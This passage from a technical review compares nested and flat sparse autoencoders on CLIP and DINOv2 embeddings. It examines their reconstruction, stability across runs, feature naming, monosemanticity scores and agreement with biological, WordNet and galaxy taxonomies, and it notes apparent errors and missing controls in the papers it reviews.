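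With very few features, a flat TopK SAE trained at $k = 32$ reconstructs slightly better than the nested SAEs. It stops improving soon after 32 features, and the SAE trained at $k = 64$ levels off similarly. The nested SAEs keep improving and soon overtake both. In neighbourhood alignment, they lead the $k = 32$ SAE and the ReLU SAEs with more than 10 features. With all features in use, they score slightly below the $k = 256$ SAE on images and above it on captions, though the caption result again depends on running that SAE far beyond the $k$ it was trained at.

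In practice, a single nested SAE can replace several flat ones and loses only a little accuracy at the short end.

Progressive recovery is a weak test of hierarchy. The ReLU SAEs, which have no nesting, also improve steadily as features are added, although they start from a worse position. The nested SAEs have an advantage because their loss directly rewards good reconstructions from the strongest features, so the test mostly confirms that training worked. It also doesn't measure what the features represent. In the earlier worked example, the error fell at every step even though "dog" came before "animal".

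### Training on text or on images

The nested SAEs transfer from images to captions fairly well. The FVU rises from 0.007 on images to 0.060 on captions with reverse weighting, and from 0.002 to 0.026 with uniform weighting. Their neighbourhood alignment on captions is 0.775 and 0.790 respectively, higher than for any ReLU or TopK SAE at this dictionary size. The two weakly penalised ReLU SAEs also transfer reasonably well, with caption FVUs of 0.041 and 0.035, so good transfer doesn't require nesting. It may depend mainly on training the SAE with all its positive activations.

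Zaigrajew and colleagues also trained nested SAEs on the CC3M captions and tested them on both image and caption embeddings. They concluded that text-trained SAEs generalise better across modalities and recommended text training for applications that use both. The uniform-weighting results support this. The text-trained SAE had an FVU of 0.015 on images, compared with 0.026 for the image-trained SAE on captions. The text-trained SAE was also somewhat sparser on both modalities and had no dead features.

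The reverse-weighting results can't confirm the pattern. In the preprint, the text-trained SAE has the same values and standard deviations on captions and images for all four measures: 84.1 per cent zeros, an FVU of 0.008, a cosine similarity of 0.996 and an alignment of 0.782. This is almost certainly a copying error, and the numbers probably belong to the captions. An FVU of 0.008 on images would be lower than the 0.015 of uniform weighting, but uniform weighting reconstructs better in all the other comparisons between the two. The alignment score is also much closer to the 0.784 of uniform weighting on captions than to its 0.877 on images. If so, the image results for this SAE are missing, and the evidence for an advantage of text training comes from a single pair of SAEs.

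The preprint contains other repeated values. For example, the TopK SAEs with $k = 128$ and $k = 256$ have identical classifier results at 6,144 features, although their reconstruction errors differ by a factor of nine. The repetitions do not affect the main figures for nested sparsity on images, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between the baselines.

### Twenty features per image

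*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* favors sparsity over accurate reconstruction. Its SAEs have about 20 active features per image, few enough to read, but a larger error. The researchers trained them on ImageNet, using a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images. The results below give the percentage of variance explained (100 minus the FVU in per cent) for CLIP's last layer, the pooled embedding.

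| Expansion factor | Flat BatchTopK | Nested dictionary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.1 | 66.8 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 77.1 | 74.1 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 78.2 | 76.0 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 0.9 |

Both columns use the same average number of active features in training, so the difference is a fair estimate of how much nesting reduces explained variance. The reduction is about three percentage points in small dictionaries and one in large ones. In layer 11, about halfway through the encoder, there is no reduction, and at expansion factors of 8 and above the nested dictionary explains slightly more variance than the flat one. Adding features helps less as dictionaries grow. At the last layer, quadrupling the dictionary from an expansion factor of 16 to 64 adds only 0.6 points for the nested version.

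The number of active features has a much larger effect. In another series of nested dictionaries, variance explained rose from 31.3 per cent with one active feature to 60.6 per cent with 10, 66.8 per cent with 20 and 74.9 per cent with 50. (The paper gives the expansion factor of this series as 16, but 66.8 per cent is its result for a factor of 1, so these were probably the smallest dictionaries.)

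At an expansion factor of 8, the nested dictionary has an FVU of 0.24, about 34 times that of nested sparsity with reverse weighting, but it uses about one fiftieth as many features per image. A fair comparison would require training both methods on the same embeddings with the same number of active features.

### Do the same features come back?

An SAE can reconstruct well and still learn different features in each training run. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured this for seven methods, including flat SAEs, nested dictionaries and their new method, ConSDL. They trained every configuration with three random seeds on two vision models (CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2) and two small language models (Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Small). For the vision models, they used the class token and patch vectors from the penultimate layer instead of the pooled embedding.

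To compare two runs, they paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs whose directions matched most closely overall. They measured agreement between the runs as the average cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical dictionaries. The table gives averages over nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity.

| Method | CLIP | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 Small |
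|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested dictionary | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Flat BatchTopK | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Flat TopK | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Averaged over the four models, nested dictionaries had the lowest agreement of the seven methods, and their agreement was lowest on CLIP. There it was 0.51 for a small dictionary with 32 active features per vector and 0.27 for a dictionary of 12,288 features with 128 active. In tests on artificial data, some dictionaries of that size had recovered almost none of the true features and still had an agreement of about 0.15 with one another. This baseline may be higher for real CLIP vectors. Choi and colleagues also paired features by the images that activate them instead of by direction, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same, so the low score doesn't depend on how they matched the features.

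Nesting may be part of the cause. Early features tend to blend in common special cases, so if two runs place a concept in different groups, they may learn different directions for it. The artificial data partly fit this explanation. When all features were equally common, so that nothing favored putting one before another, agreement in the smallest dictionary was 0.69 for nested dictionaries and 0.97 for TopK. When some features were much more common than others, the scores were 0.64 and 0.69, but the gap narrowed only because TopK became much less stable.

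This instability matters for anyone who wants to read a concept hierarchy from a nested dictionary, since a second run might produce a different hierarchy. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem. With an expansion factor of 4 on CLIP, the nested dictionaries explained only about one percentage point less variance than the BatchTopK ones, but their agreement between runs was 0.14 to 0.21 lower. That agreement is averaged over the whole dictionary, however, and the first prefix could be more stable than the rest. Choi and colleagues didn't test nested sparsity, so the stability of the SAEs trained by Zaigrajew and colleagues is still unknown.

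ConSDL achieves its higher agreement by dropping the encoder and solving a separate optimisation problem for each input. On CLIP with 12,288 features, this made training about five times slower than with a nested dictionary, and made computing activations after training about 35 times slower.

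## Naming the features and checking that each stands for one concept

Training gives each feature a direction but no name. To name a language model's features, researchers usually show a second language model some texts that activate a feature and ask what the texts have in common. CLIP allows a method that needs less computation, because its text encoder puts words in the same space as the features' directions. Researchers can compare a feature's direction with the embeddings of thousands of words and name the feature after the word whose embedding is closest. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues proposed this in *Discover-then-Name* (2024), and Zaigrajew and colleagues adapted it for their nested-sparsity SAEs.

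### Matching directions to words

Their vocabulary consists of the most frequent single words in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image–text pairs. They embed each word with CLIP's text encoder and apply the same centring and scaling as in training. For a feature with direction $p$, the best word is

$$\underset{v \in V}{\arg\max}\; \frac{p \cdot t_v}{\|p\|\,\|t_v\|}$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $t_v$ is the embedding of word $v$.

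The SAE subtracts its learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from every embedding before encoding it, so subtracting it from the word embeddings too would be consistent. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried this, but the similarities clustered around 0.1 and peaked at 0.15 to 0.2, even for matches that looked right to them. With the offset left in, correct matches scored above 0.42. More than 95 per cent of words had the same best feature either way, so they left it in. The threshold of 0.42 applies only when the offset is left in.

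The closest word can still be a poor match, so a name has to meet three conditions:

- The similarity is above 0.42.
- The best match is more than twice as similar as the runner-up.
- Each feature keeps only its closest word, because the vocabulary has near-duplicates such as "bird" and "birdie".

The table shows how many matches survive in dictionaries of 6,144 features.

| SAE | Similarity above 0.42 | And one word per feature | And twice the runner-up |
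|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $\lambda = 0.03$ | 3,308 | 874 | 97 |
| ReLU, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 351 | 77 | 8 |
| TopK, $k = 32$ | 4,081 | 1,021 | 216 |
| TopK, $k = 64$ | 3,797 | 873 | 238 |
| TopK, $k = 256$ | 943 | 168 | 134 |
| Nested sparsity, reverse weighting | 1,136 | 237 | 140 |
| Nested sparsity, uniform weighting | 907 | 195 | 125 |

The first column probably counts words instead of features. The paper describes these numbers as shares of 37,445 "neurons", far more than the dictionary contains but a plausible vocabulary size. If so, the second column is much smaller because several words often share one feature.

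With reverse weighting, 140 features (2.3 per cent) get a valid name, compared with 238 (3.9 per cent) for the best TopK SAE. When reverse weighting is used with a larger dictionary of 24,576 features, only 121 get one.

The names that pass look accurate in the examples Zaigrajew and colleagues show. Feature 3552 matches "smile" with a similarity of 0.59, and the images and captions that activate it most are about smiling. The naming step used neither the images nor the captions, so they provide an independent check of the name. Other named features respond to particular colours and textures, lights in darkness, groups of three, or Germany.

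### Why so few features get a name

Part of the problem is the vocabulary, which has no phrases, includes many words that don't describe anything visible, and repeats some concepts, as in "blue", "blau" and "bleu". According to the paper, the runner-up is the second-closest word to the same feature, so a good "blue" feature would fail because "bleu" is also close to it. Taken literally, this rule should also reject "smile" if "smiling" is in the vocabulary. Zaigrajew and colleagues may instead have compared the two features closest to each word.

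But the vocabulary can't explain the differences between SAEs, because all of them were matched against the same words and the counts still range from 8 to 238. These counts are also fairer to the TopK SAEs than the reconstruction results were, because naming depends only on the directions in the dictionary, not on how the SAE was run afterwards. Zaigrajew and colleagues take the higher counts for TopK as evidence that sparsity makes features more specialised.

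TopK's lead depends on the criteria, though. The SAE with $k = 64$ has 3.7 times as many named features as reverse weighting before the runner-up test, but 1.7 times as many after it. Many of its features are close to a word but don't match it distinctively. Zaigrajew and colleagues also looked at unusually strong activations, above 15, on ImageNet validation images. In the TopK SAE with $k = 32$, only 6 of 113 such cases involved a validly named feature, compared with 8 of 21 for reverse weighting. They suggest that a strict limit on active features causes the SAE to form composite features, although the counts are small.

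General concepts are the hardest to name this way. In an example from Zaigrajew and colleagues, the word "mammal" may be similar to both a "cat" feature and a "dog" feature, so neither is a clear match. Conversely, a feature for mammals in general might be close to "mammal", "animal" and "dog". The runner-up test would reject the match in both cases, so the features that should sit at the top of a hierarchical SAE's hierarchy are the most likely to remain unnamed. Zaigrajew and colleagues address this by reading the list of closest words by hand. If the list consists of dog breeds, the feature may stand for dogs.

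### Scoring a feature without naming it

One can also check whether a feature stands for a single concept without naming it. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* introduces a monosemanticity score for this, based on the similarity between the images that activate a feature.

The calculation first rescales a feature's activations over $N$ images to run from 0 to 1. Call the result for image $n$ $\tilde{a}_n$. A separate image encoder, DINOv2 in the main experiments, supplies the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of each pair of images. The score is the average similarity, with each pair weighted by the product of its two activations:

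$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

Suppose a feature has activations of 1, 1 and 0.5 on three images and zero on all others. The first two images have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.3 with the third. The three pairs have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is $(0.9 + 0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.6$.

The equation printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs, $N(N-1)$, instead of the sum of the weights. This must be a mistake, because the paper reports scores of up to 1.00, and with that divisor a feature that fired at full strength on 50 identical pictures out of 50,000 would score about 0.000001.

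To see whether the score agrees with human judgement, the researchers ran a study with 71 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each of the 1,000 questions showed two grids with the 16 images that most strongly activated two different features or original neurons. Participants chose the grid that looked more similar and focused on one thing, and the majority of three answers counted. They agreed with the score in 79.0 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50. Agreement was 55.7 per cent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and rose to 93.5 per cent for differences of 0.8 to 0.9. (The paper's appendix gives 100 per cent for that last group, which contained 63 pairs.)

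The study supports using the score to tell very coherent features from very incoherent ones, but the score is less useful for small differences. The participants judged only the top 16 images, so the study can't show whether a feature means something else at lower activations. They also judged how similar the images were, which isn't quite the same as whether the feature stands for one concept. A good "bird" feature should score lower than a good "rooster" feature because birds vary more, so some researchers use a low score as a sign of generality.

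### Nested dictionaries against flat ones

The paper concludes that nested dictionaries achieve "overall superior" monosemanticity. On CLIP's last layer, their advantage is large in the main table, which gives the score of the single best feature in each SAE, but the average scores in the appendix are much closer.

| Expansion factor | Best, flat BatchTopK | Best, nested | Average, flat BatchTopK | Average, nested |
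|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The best score is weak evidence of the quality of a dictionary with thousands of features, because a feature that fires on just two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1. The scores within each dictionary have a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19, while the dictionaries' average scores differ by at most 0.04. When two features' scores differed by that little in the user study, participants agreed with the score only slightly more often than chance.

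Even this small advantage depends on the encoder that measures similarity. When the researchers replaced DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model, the last-layer averages were within 0.02 of each other at every dictionary size, and the flat SAE was ahead at the largest. SAEs trained on SigLIP gave similar results. Sparsity affects the scores far more. In one series of nested dictionaries, the average fell from 0.37 with one active feature per image to 0.16 with 20 and 0.07 with 50.

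SAE features score much higher than CLIP's original neurons, which score about 0.01, but part of this improvement comes from responding to fewer images. A neuron is active to some degree on most images, so its score is close to the average similarity of two random images.

The score also doesn't show whether two features stand for the same concept. To check this, the researchers compared the top 16 images for every pair of features in a nested dictionary of 12,288. The shared images made up more than half of the two sets combined in only 20 of about 75 million pairs. This rules out many exact copies, but the check could easily miss two "dog" features whose top images show different dogs.

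### Naming features of image patches

The features named so far all come from the pooled embedding. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) instead train a nested dictionary on CLIP's patch vectors, so each feature also has a location. They call the result a Concept Foundation Model.

CLIP's patch vectors are noisy, so a small added layer first smooths them. This layer, trained to imitate the self-supervised image model DINO, estimates which patches belong together and averages their vectors. The SAE, with an expansion factor of 16, then learns 8,192 features from about two billion patches in a collection of 12 million web images. BatchTopK activates 12 features per patch on average. The dictionary has six nested groups, from about 65 features in the first to about 4,400 in the last, and explains roughly 73 per cent of the variance.

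Next, Wittenmayer and colleagues look for parents and children by checking which features fire on the same patches. For a possible parent $u$ and child $v$, they compute

$$C_{uv} = \frac{\sum_{p\,:\,u \text{ and } v \text{ active}} A_{vp}}{\sum_{p\,:\,v \text{ active}} A_{vp}}$$

where $A_{vp}$ is the activation of $v$ on patch $p$. If at least 75 per cent of the child's total activation falls on patches where the parent is also active, they draw an arrow from parent to child. They chose this threshold by inspecting the resulting hierarchies. Working with patches helps here, because cows and fields often share an image but less often a patch. The children can be parts as well as kinds. Under "motor car", for example, the graph includes alloy wheels, which in turn have a child for the rim.

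The hierarchy helps with naming. Wittenmayer and colleagues found that plain word matching works well for the general features in the first group but fails for later ones. The apparent contradiction with the "mammal" problem comes from different matching criteria. Zaigrajew and colleagues require the best word to match clearly better than the runner-up, while Wittenmayer and colleagues accept the closest word regardless of the margin.

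Specific features are also harder to name in a nested dictionary, because they only need to encode what the earlier features leave out. In the rooster example, the word "rooster" might have the embedding $b + r$, while the late feature has only the direction $r$. Their cosine similarity is then 0.71 instead of 1, and an unrelated word could be closer. One feature for baked potatoes got the name "Inspiron", a laptop brand. Adding the direction of its parent, "potatoes", fixed this. The method adds the directions of all parents, weighted by how strongly they fire alongside the child, and the SAE's learned offset. It also uses a larger vocabulary that includes phrases, and tries each entry in sentences that suit nouns, verbs or adjectives.

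In a user study, participants looked at each feature's top five images, with the relevant regions highlighted, and rated more than half of about 900 features as mostly or completely consistent. Wittenmayer and colleagues excluded participants who gave high ratings to random sets of images. This removes careless answers, but it also prevents the random sets from serving as an independent baseline. Features that fire frequently received slightly lower consistency ratings, and participants' own labels for them were a little further from the assigned names. So general features are somewhat harder for people to name, too.

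Participants also rated most parent–child pairs as mostly or fully related. It is less certain which feature in each pair is the parent. GPT-5.5 judged 1,000 pairs and found both features consistent in 727. Of those, it found a clear parent and child in 376, just over half, and agreed with the graph on 300 of the 376 (80 per cent).

GPT-5-mini checked the names by judging whether each image's ten strongest concepts appeared in it. The Concept Foundation Model's names scored 42.8 percentage points higher than names drawn at random from its own dictionary. The corresponding margins were 26.2 points for the nested-sparsity SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues and 20.4 points for the original method of Rao and colleagues. The three systems differ in their vocabularies, training data and use of patches, so this comparison can't show which of these differences helped.

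The features locate parts of objects reasonably well. When the best-fitting feature was chosen separately for each labelled part in each image, it overlapped the part by 44 per cent on average (the shared area divided by the combined area). The overlap fell to 15 per cent when a single feature had to fit the same kind of part across images.

Nesting contributes little to these results. Wittenmayer and colleagues replaced the nested dictionary with a flat BatchTopK SAE and got almost the same overlap, consistency and classification accuracy. Removing the smoothing step had a much larger effect, lowering consistency from 15.4 to 11.8 per cent and average accuracy at labelling image regions from 41.4 to 28.3. They build their graph by counting which features fire together, which works on any SAE, including the flat TopK SAE of Grandien and colleagues. This weakens Wittenmayer and colleagues'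 argument that flat SAEs can't provide a hierarchy.

A classifier that uses the concept layer's features is only slightly less accurate on ImageNet than one that uses CLIP's embeddings directly, at 78.9 per cent compared with 80.2 per cent.

### Testing features against human annotations

The most direct test compares features with labels people have already given to images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. They trained flat SAEs and nested dictionaries, with 128 to 4,096 features, on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings of these images.

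For each label, they looked for the feature whose on/off pattern best matched it, as measured by the F1 score. This score combines how often the feature is right when it fires with how many of the labelled images it fires on. They also tried small groups of features, counting a group as on if any member fired. Because larger dictionaries match more labels by chance, they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

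A feature might still match a concept only because it responds to something else, such as a background that usually accompanies the object. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to produce more than 5,000 pairs of pictures meant to differ in one respect, such as a changed breast pattern or a missing umbrella. Features matched to an added attribute should switch on, and features matched to a removed one should switch off.

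They first checked whether common measures can tell a trained SAE from an untrained one. Their own two tests could, but the average monosemanticity score was nearly the same for both. They acknowledge that the score was designed for single features, but the table above also reports averages of it. Neighbourhood alignment, which Zaigrajew and colleagues also report, did worse, with the untrained SAE scoring higher than the trained ones. This is probably because even a random projection roughly preserves which embeddings are close together, so a high score doesn't require meaningful features.

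Groups of up to three features matched the labels better than single features in every kind of SAE. When up to 20 features were allowed, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer. A labelled concept is often spread over several features, so a method that assigns one word to each feature will miss some concepts that the SAE represents. All the SAEs performed much worse than a classifier trained directly on the labels, so the embeddings contain information that the features don't isolate.

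Nested dictionaries showed no clear advantage over flat SAEs. On CLIP embeddings of the bird photographs, their match with the labels peaked at only 256 features. On the everyday scenes, their response to the edits improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while flat SAEs peaked at smaller sizes. The nested dictionaries still scored lower overall. For flat SAEs, a larger dictionary often improved the match with the labels but worsened the response to edits. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, though they trained on fairly small data sets, and a larger collection may support more features.

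Some failures would be hard to notice from a feature's top images. One feature from a flat TopK SAE was the best match for "sports ball", but its top four images were all of tennis, and one had no visible ball. The feature seems to stand for tennis, and because tennis scenes look alike, it could still get a high monosemanticity score.

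## Comparing learned levels with biological and WordNet taxonomies

Testing whether general concepts come before specific ones in a dictionary requires labels with levels, which the bird and object labels that Klotz and colleagues used don't have. Biological taxonomy and WordNet both provide them. Biologists sort species into kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders, families and genera. WordNet, a database of English words, links each noun to more general ones, such as "corgi" to "dog". If a nested dictionary learns general concepts first, its early features should match the upper levels of these taxonomies and its later features the lower levels.

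### Depth in the species tree

The most direct test on CLIP is the iNaturalist experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. The iNaturalist tree has 10,000 species and more than 16,000 nodes, according to *GHiML* (2026). The nested dictionary's prefix sizes follow the number of groups at each of the tree's top five ranks. However, the expansion factor of 2 probably set the largest size, 1,536, which is twice CLIP's 768 dimensions, so it only approximately matches the number of families.

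To place a feature in the tree, the researchers take the 16 images that activate it most and look up the species in each. For each of the 120 pairs of images, they find the lowest common ancestor, the most specific group that contains both species. Its depth is 1 for a kingdom, 2 for a phylum, 3 for a class, 4 for an order, and so on to 7 for a species. The feature's depth is the average over all pairs.

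Suppose a feature had only three top images, of a robin, a crow and a frog. The robin and the crow belong to the same order, so their common ancestor has a depth of 4. Each bird shares only a phylum with the frog, which gives a depth of 2. The feature's depth is the average over the three pairs, (4 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 2.7.

| Group | Rank that set the size | Features added | Average depth | Average monosemanticity | Highest monosemanticity |
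|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kingdom | 3 | 3.33 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 2 | Phylum | 13 | 2.92 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Class | 53 | 3.85 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 4 | Order | 290 | 3.86 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 5 | Family | 1,177 | 4.06 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The researchers conclude that depth correlates with level, which suggests that the learned hierarchy can line up with the human one. The depths support this only weakly, because the features in the first group, which should be the most general, are on average deeper in the tree than those in the second. The first group has only three features, so a single outlier could be responsible. For example, depths of 2.5, 2.5 and 5 would average 3.33.

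The average depths also span little more than one rank. If the first group matched kingdoms and the last matched families, the averages should run from not far above 1 to at least 5, since the last group's top images would share at least a family. Some of this narrowness may be due to the measure. A feature for animals in general could respond most strongly to birds, and its top 16 images would then make it look like a bird feature.

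The average can also hide a mixture. For example, a feature's top images might be eight photographs of one mushroom species and eight of one bird species. The 56 pairs within a species have a depth of 7 and the 64 mixed pairs have a depth of 0, so the feature's depth is about 3.3. A good feature for a class such as birds would score close to that, but this feature doesn't correspond to any group in the tree.

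### Two missing controls

The published table has no control, and two would help. The first is to assign the 1,536 features to the five groups at random many times and recompute the depths. Each shuffled group would average about 4.0, the mean for the whole dictionary, and the smallest groups' averages would vary the most. In the published table, only the first two groups, which have 16 features in total, are clearly below 4.0.

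Shuffling would show whether that is chance. The paper doesn't report how much the features vary, so only a rough guess is possible without it. If individual features typically differ from the mean by about one rank, the average of a random group of three would fall within 0.6 of the mean about two-thirds of the time, and the average of a random group of 13 would fall within 0.3 equally often. The first group's 3.33 could then easily be chance, but the second group's 2.92 probably isn't.

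The second control is a flat SAE of the same size. Any SAE has some features that fire on many images and others that fire on few. One could sort the flat SAE's features by total squared activation, cut the list at the same five points and compute the same depths. If the depths rose just as much, the nested loss would only have sorted features that a flat SAE learns anyway. If they rose less, that would be evidence that nesting produces general features that a flat SAE lacks.

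Average monosemanticity, the similarity of the images that activate a feature, gives a cleaner result than depth because it rises at every step. The rise in the highest score means less, since a group of 1,177 features will contain more extreme values than a group of three. Grandien and colleagues checked whether monosemanticity reflects how specific a concept is. They took the WordNet tree of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and treated each node as a feature that is on for images in its class and off for all others. The child scored higher than its parent in 94 per cent of pairs.

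Specific concepts have higher scores, at least when the concepts are coherent. But an SAE feature can also score low because it responds to unrelated images, so the rise from 0.06 to 0.24 could mean that the dictionary runs from general to specific features or from incoherent to coherent ones. Even a perfect ordering from general to specific wouldn't have to follow the species tree, since the score doesn't use a taxonomy.

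Biological taxonomy may also be hard for an image model to match. *Global and Local Entailment Learning for Natural World Imagery* (2025) compared several models on iNaturalist and found that all of them did worse at class, order and family than at genus and species. Biologists group organisms mainly by descent, and members of the same order can look very different. An SAE could therefore learn a sensible hierarchy of visual concepts that matches the middle ranks poorly.

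### WordNet groups in DINOv2

In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used WordNet to look for general concepts in DINOv2. They trained 40 flat ReLU SAEs on ImageNet, one for the class token at each of the model's 40 layers. Each SAE has 12,288 features.

For each feature, they list the ImageNet classes that activate it and find the smallest WordNet group containing them all, called the lowest common hypernym. *Ontological coverage* is then the share of that group's ImageNet classes that activate the feature:

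$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

where $C$ is the set of classes that activate the feature, $h$ is their lowest common hypernym, and $L(h)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes under $h$. A second measure, *LCH height*, is the average number of steps from the classes in $C$ up to $h$, so it is larger for more general groups.

ImageNet has two breeds of corgi. A feature that fires on both and on nothing else has "corgi" as its lowest common hypernym, a coverage of 1 and a height of 1. If it also fires on tabby cats, the smallest group containing all three includes every dog breed, more than 100 classes, and coverage drops below 0.03. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that one stray class can lower an otherwise coherent feature's coverage this much. They also note that a feature for a single class always has a coverage of 1, so they consider coverage and height together. They don't specify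 how many images of a class must activate a feature before the class counts, although a loose rule would include many stray classes.

In the early layers, the class token contains almost no information about the image. A linear classifier can't use it there, and an SAE can reconstruct it with very few active features. At layer 24, most features fire either on one class or on many dissimilar ones. One partial exception is a feature that fires on seven kinds of bird with a coverage of 0.119, which implies that ImageNet has 59 bird classes. By layer 36, there are 90 features that fire on more than one class and have a coverage of exactly 1, including features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. Olson and colleagues write in their discussion that early layers align better with the hierarchy, but this contradicts their results and is probably a slip.

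Ninety features are less than 1 per cent of the dictionary at that layer, so the number expected by chance matters. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, adds a comparison with chance and counts features across all 40 layers.

| | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
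|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| DINOv2's original units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

The SAEs find about 80 times as many complete groups as random vectors do, so chance does not explain the result. The 479 features may represent fewer than 479 distinct groups, however, because the same group can appear at several layers.

Most of the groups are probably small. A feature that misses one class in a group of 20 still has a coverage of 0.95, but a feature that misses one in a group of two, three or four has a coverage of at most 0.75. If large groups were common, many features would probably miss a class and fall between the two thresholds, but only 114 do. The examples are consistent with this, since ImageNet has only two classes of whale and five of sharks and rays. These features are more general than single classes but still far below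 "animal" or "artefact" in the tree.

These SAEs are all flat, so the result shows that general features can appear without nesting. It is evidence for hierarchy in DINOv2 or in the images, but not evidence that Matryoshka training helps. The same measure could test what nesting adds. If absorption keeps a "bird" feature from activating on any rooster, the feature misses the rooster class and its coverage falls below 1. If nesting prevents absorption, a nested dictionary trained on the same class tokens should have more groups with full coverage than a flat one, especially among large groups.

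### Galaxies and a decision tree

*Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (Wu and Walmsley, 2025) tests a nested dictionary against a human classification scheme for galaxies. It uses images from the Euclid space telescope and labels from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by answering a series of questions. The first question is whether the galaxy is smooth or has features such as a disk, and the answer determines which questions follow.

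Wu and Walmsley trained nested dictionaries, with groups of 64, 64, 128 and so on up to 1,024 features, on the embeddings of two image models. These were Zoobot, which was trained on Galaxy Zoo labels, and a masked autoencoder, which was trained without labels to fill in hidden parts of three million images. For each feature, they computed the rank correlation with each of 46 Galaxy Zoo labels and kept the largest absolute value. The table gives the averages, with principal component analysis (PCA) for comparison.

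| Features | Zoobot | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 PCA components | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 5 most frequently active SAE features | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| First 64 PCA components | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 64 most frequently active SAE features | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Random features | 0.04 | 0.01 |

For Zoobot, PCA captures the main distinctions better with five components, but the SAE matches more of the labels overall. The first PCA component has a correlation of about 0.87 and separates smooth galaxies from the rest. The SAE still leads at 64 features when Wu and Walmsley leave out the first question in the tree. For the masked autoencoder, the SAE leads throughout, but most of its best matches are with labels for image defects, such as saturated stars, rather than kinds of galaxy.

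With Zoobot, the average correlation falls from about 0.3 for the 64 most active features to about 0.1 in the last group, while with the masked autoencoder it hardly changes from group to group. The decline could mean that early features stand for the broad distinctions in the tree and late ones for details the tree doesn't cover. But it could also arise because late features tend to fire less often, and a feature that is zero on nearly every image can't have a high rank correlation with a label that varies across all of them.

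Neither result shows that the dictionary's levels match the tree's levels. Wu and Walmsley keep only the best of 46 correlations for each feature, so their averages don't show whether the early groups match early questions and the late groups match late ones. They did not include a flat SAE, either. Their main purpose was to find concepts missing from the Galaxy Zoo tree, so the features that match no label may be the most interesting. They report several missing concepts, including dust lanes in edge-on disk galaxies.

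### Structure that was there before training

Agreement with a taxonomy might also reflect similarities among the pictures more than what the encoder has learned. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) tested CLIP's embeddings, without an SAE, for a geometric property that should hold if they encode a concept hierarchy. Text embeddings had this property only after training, but image embeddings approximately had it even when the encoder's weights were random. The paper does not establish why, but part of the explanation may be that even a random network tends to give similar vectors to similar pictures, and closely related animals often look alike.

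The iNaturalist and WordNet tests therefore need another control, an SAE trained on the embeddings of an untrained encoder. If its features also went from shallow to deep in the species tree, or also covered whole WordNet groups, we could conclude little about CLIP or DINOv2 from the agreement. Olson and colleagues' random vectors can't serve as this control because they replace the SAE's learned directions, not the encoder.

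### Building the tree in

Researchers can also build a chosen taxonomy into the dictionary by hand. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) does this with trees such as WordNet. Its dictionary contains the differences between each concept and its parent, so the embedding of a cat photograph becomes "animal", plus "mammal minus animal", plus "cat minus mammal". If the dictionary contained the concepts themselves, the sparsest description of the photograph would just be "cat". The same incentive towards sparsity causes absorption in a flat SAE.

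When a method's designers supply the tree, the learned levels' agreement with it is not evidence of anything. A better test is whether the upper levels can correctly place new concepts. *TaxoSAE* (2026) reports such a test on a language model. The researchers trained an SAE with labelled slots for 18 animals and for two levels of groups above them, then asked the model questions about 24 other animals. The right intermediate group, such as "mammal", ranked first for 63.9 per cent of the questions and the right top-level group for 76.1 per cent, compared with 26.0 and 56.8 per cent for an SAE trained without labels.

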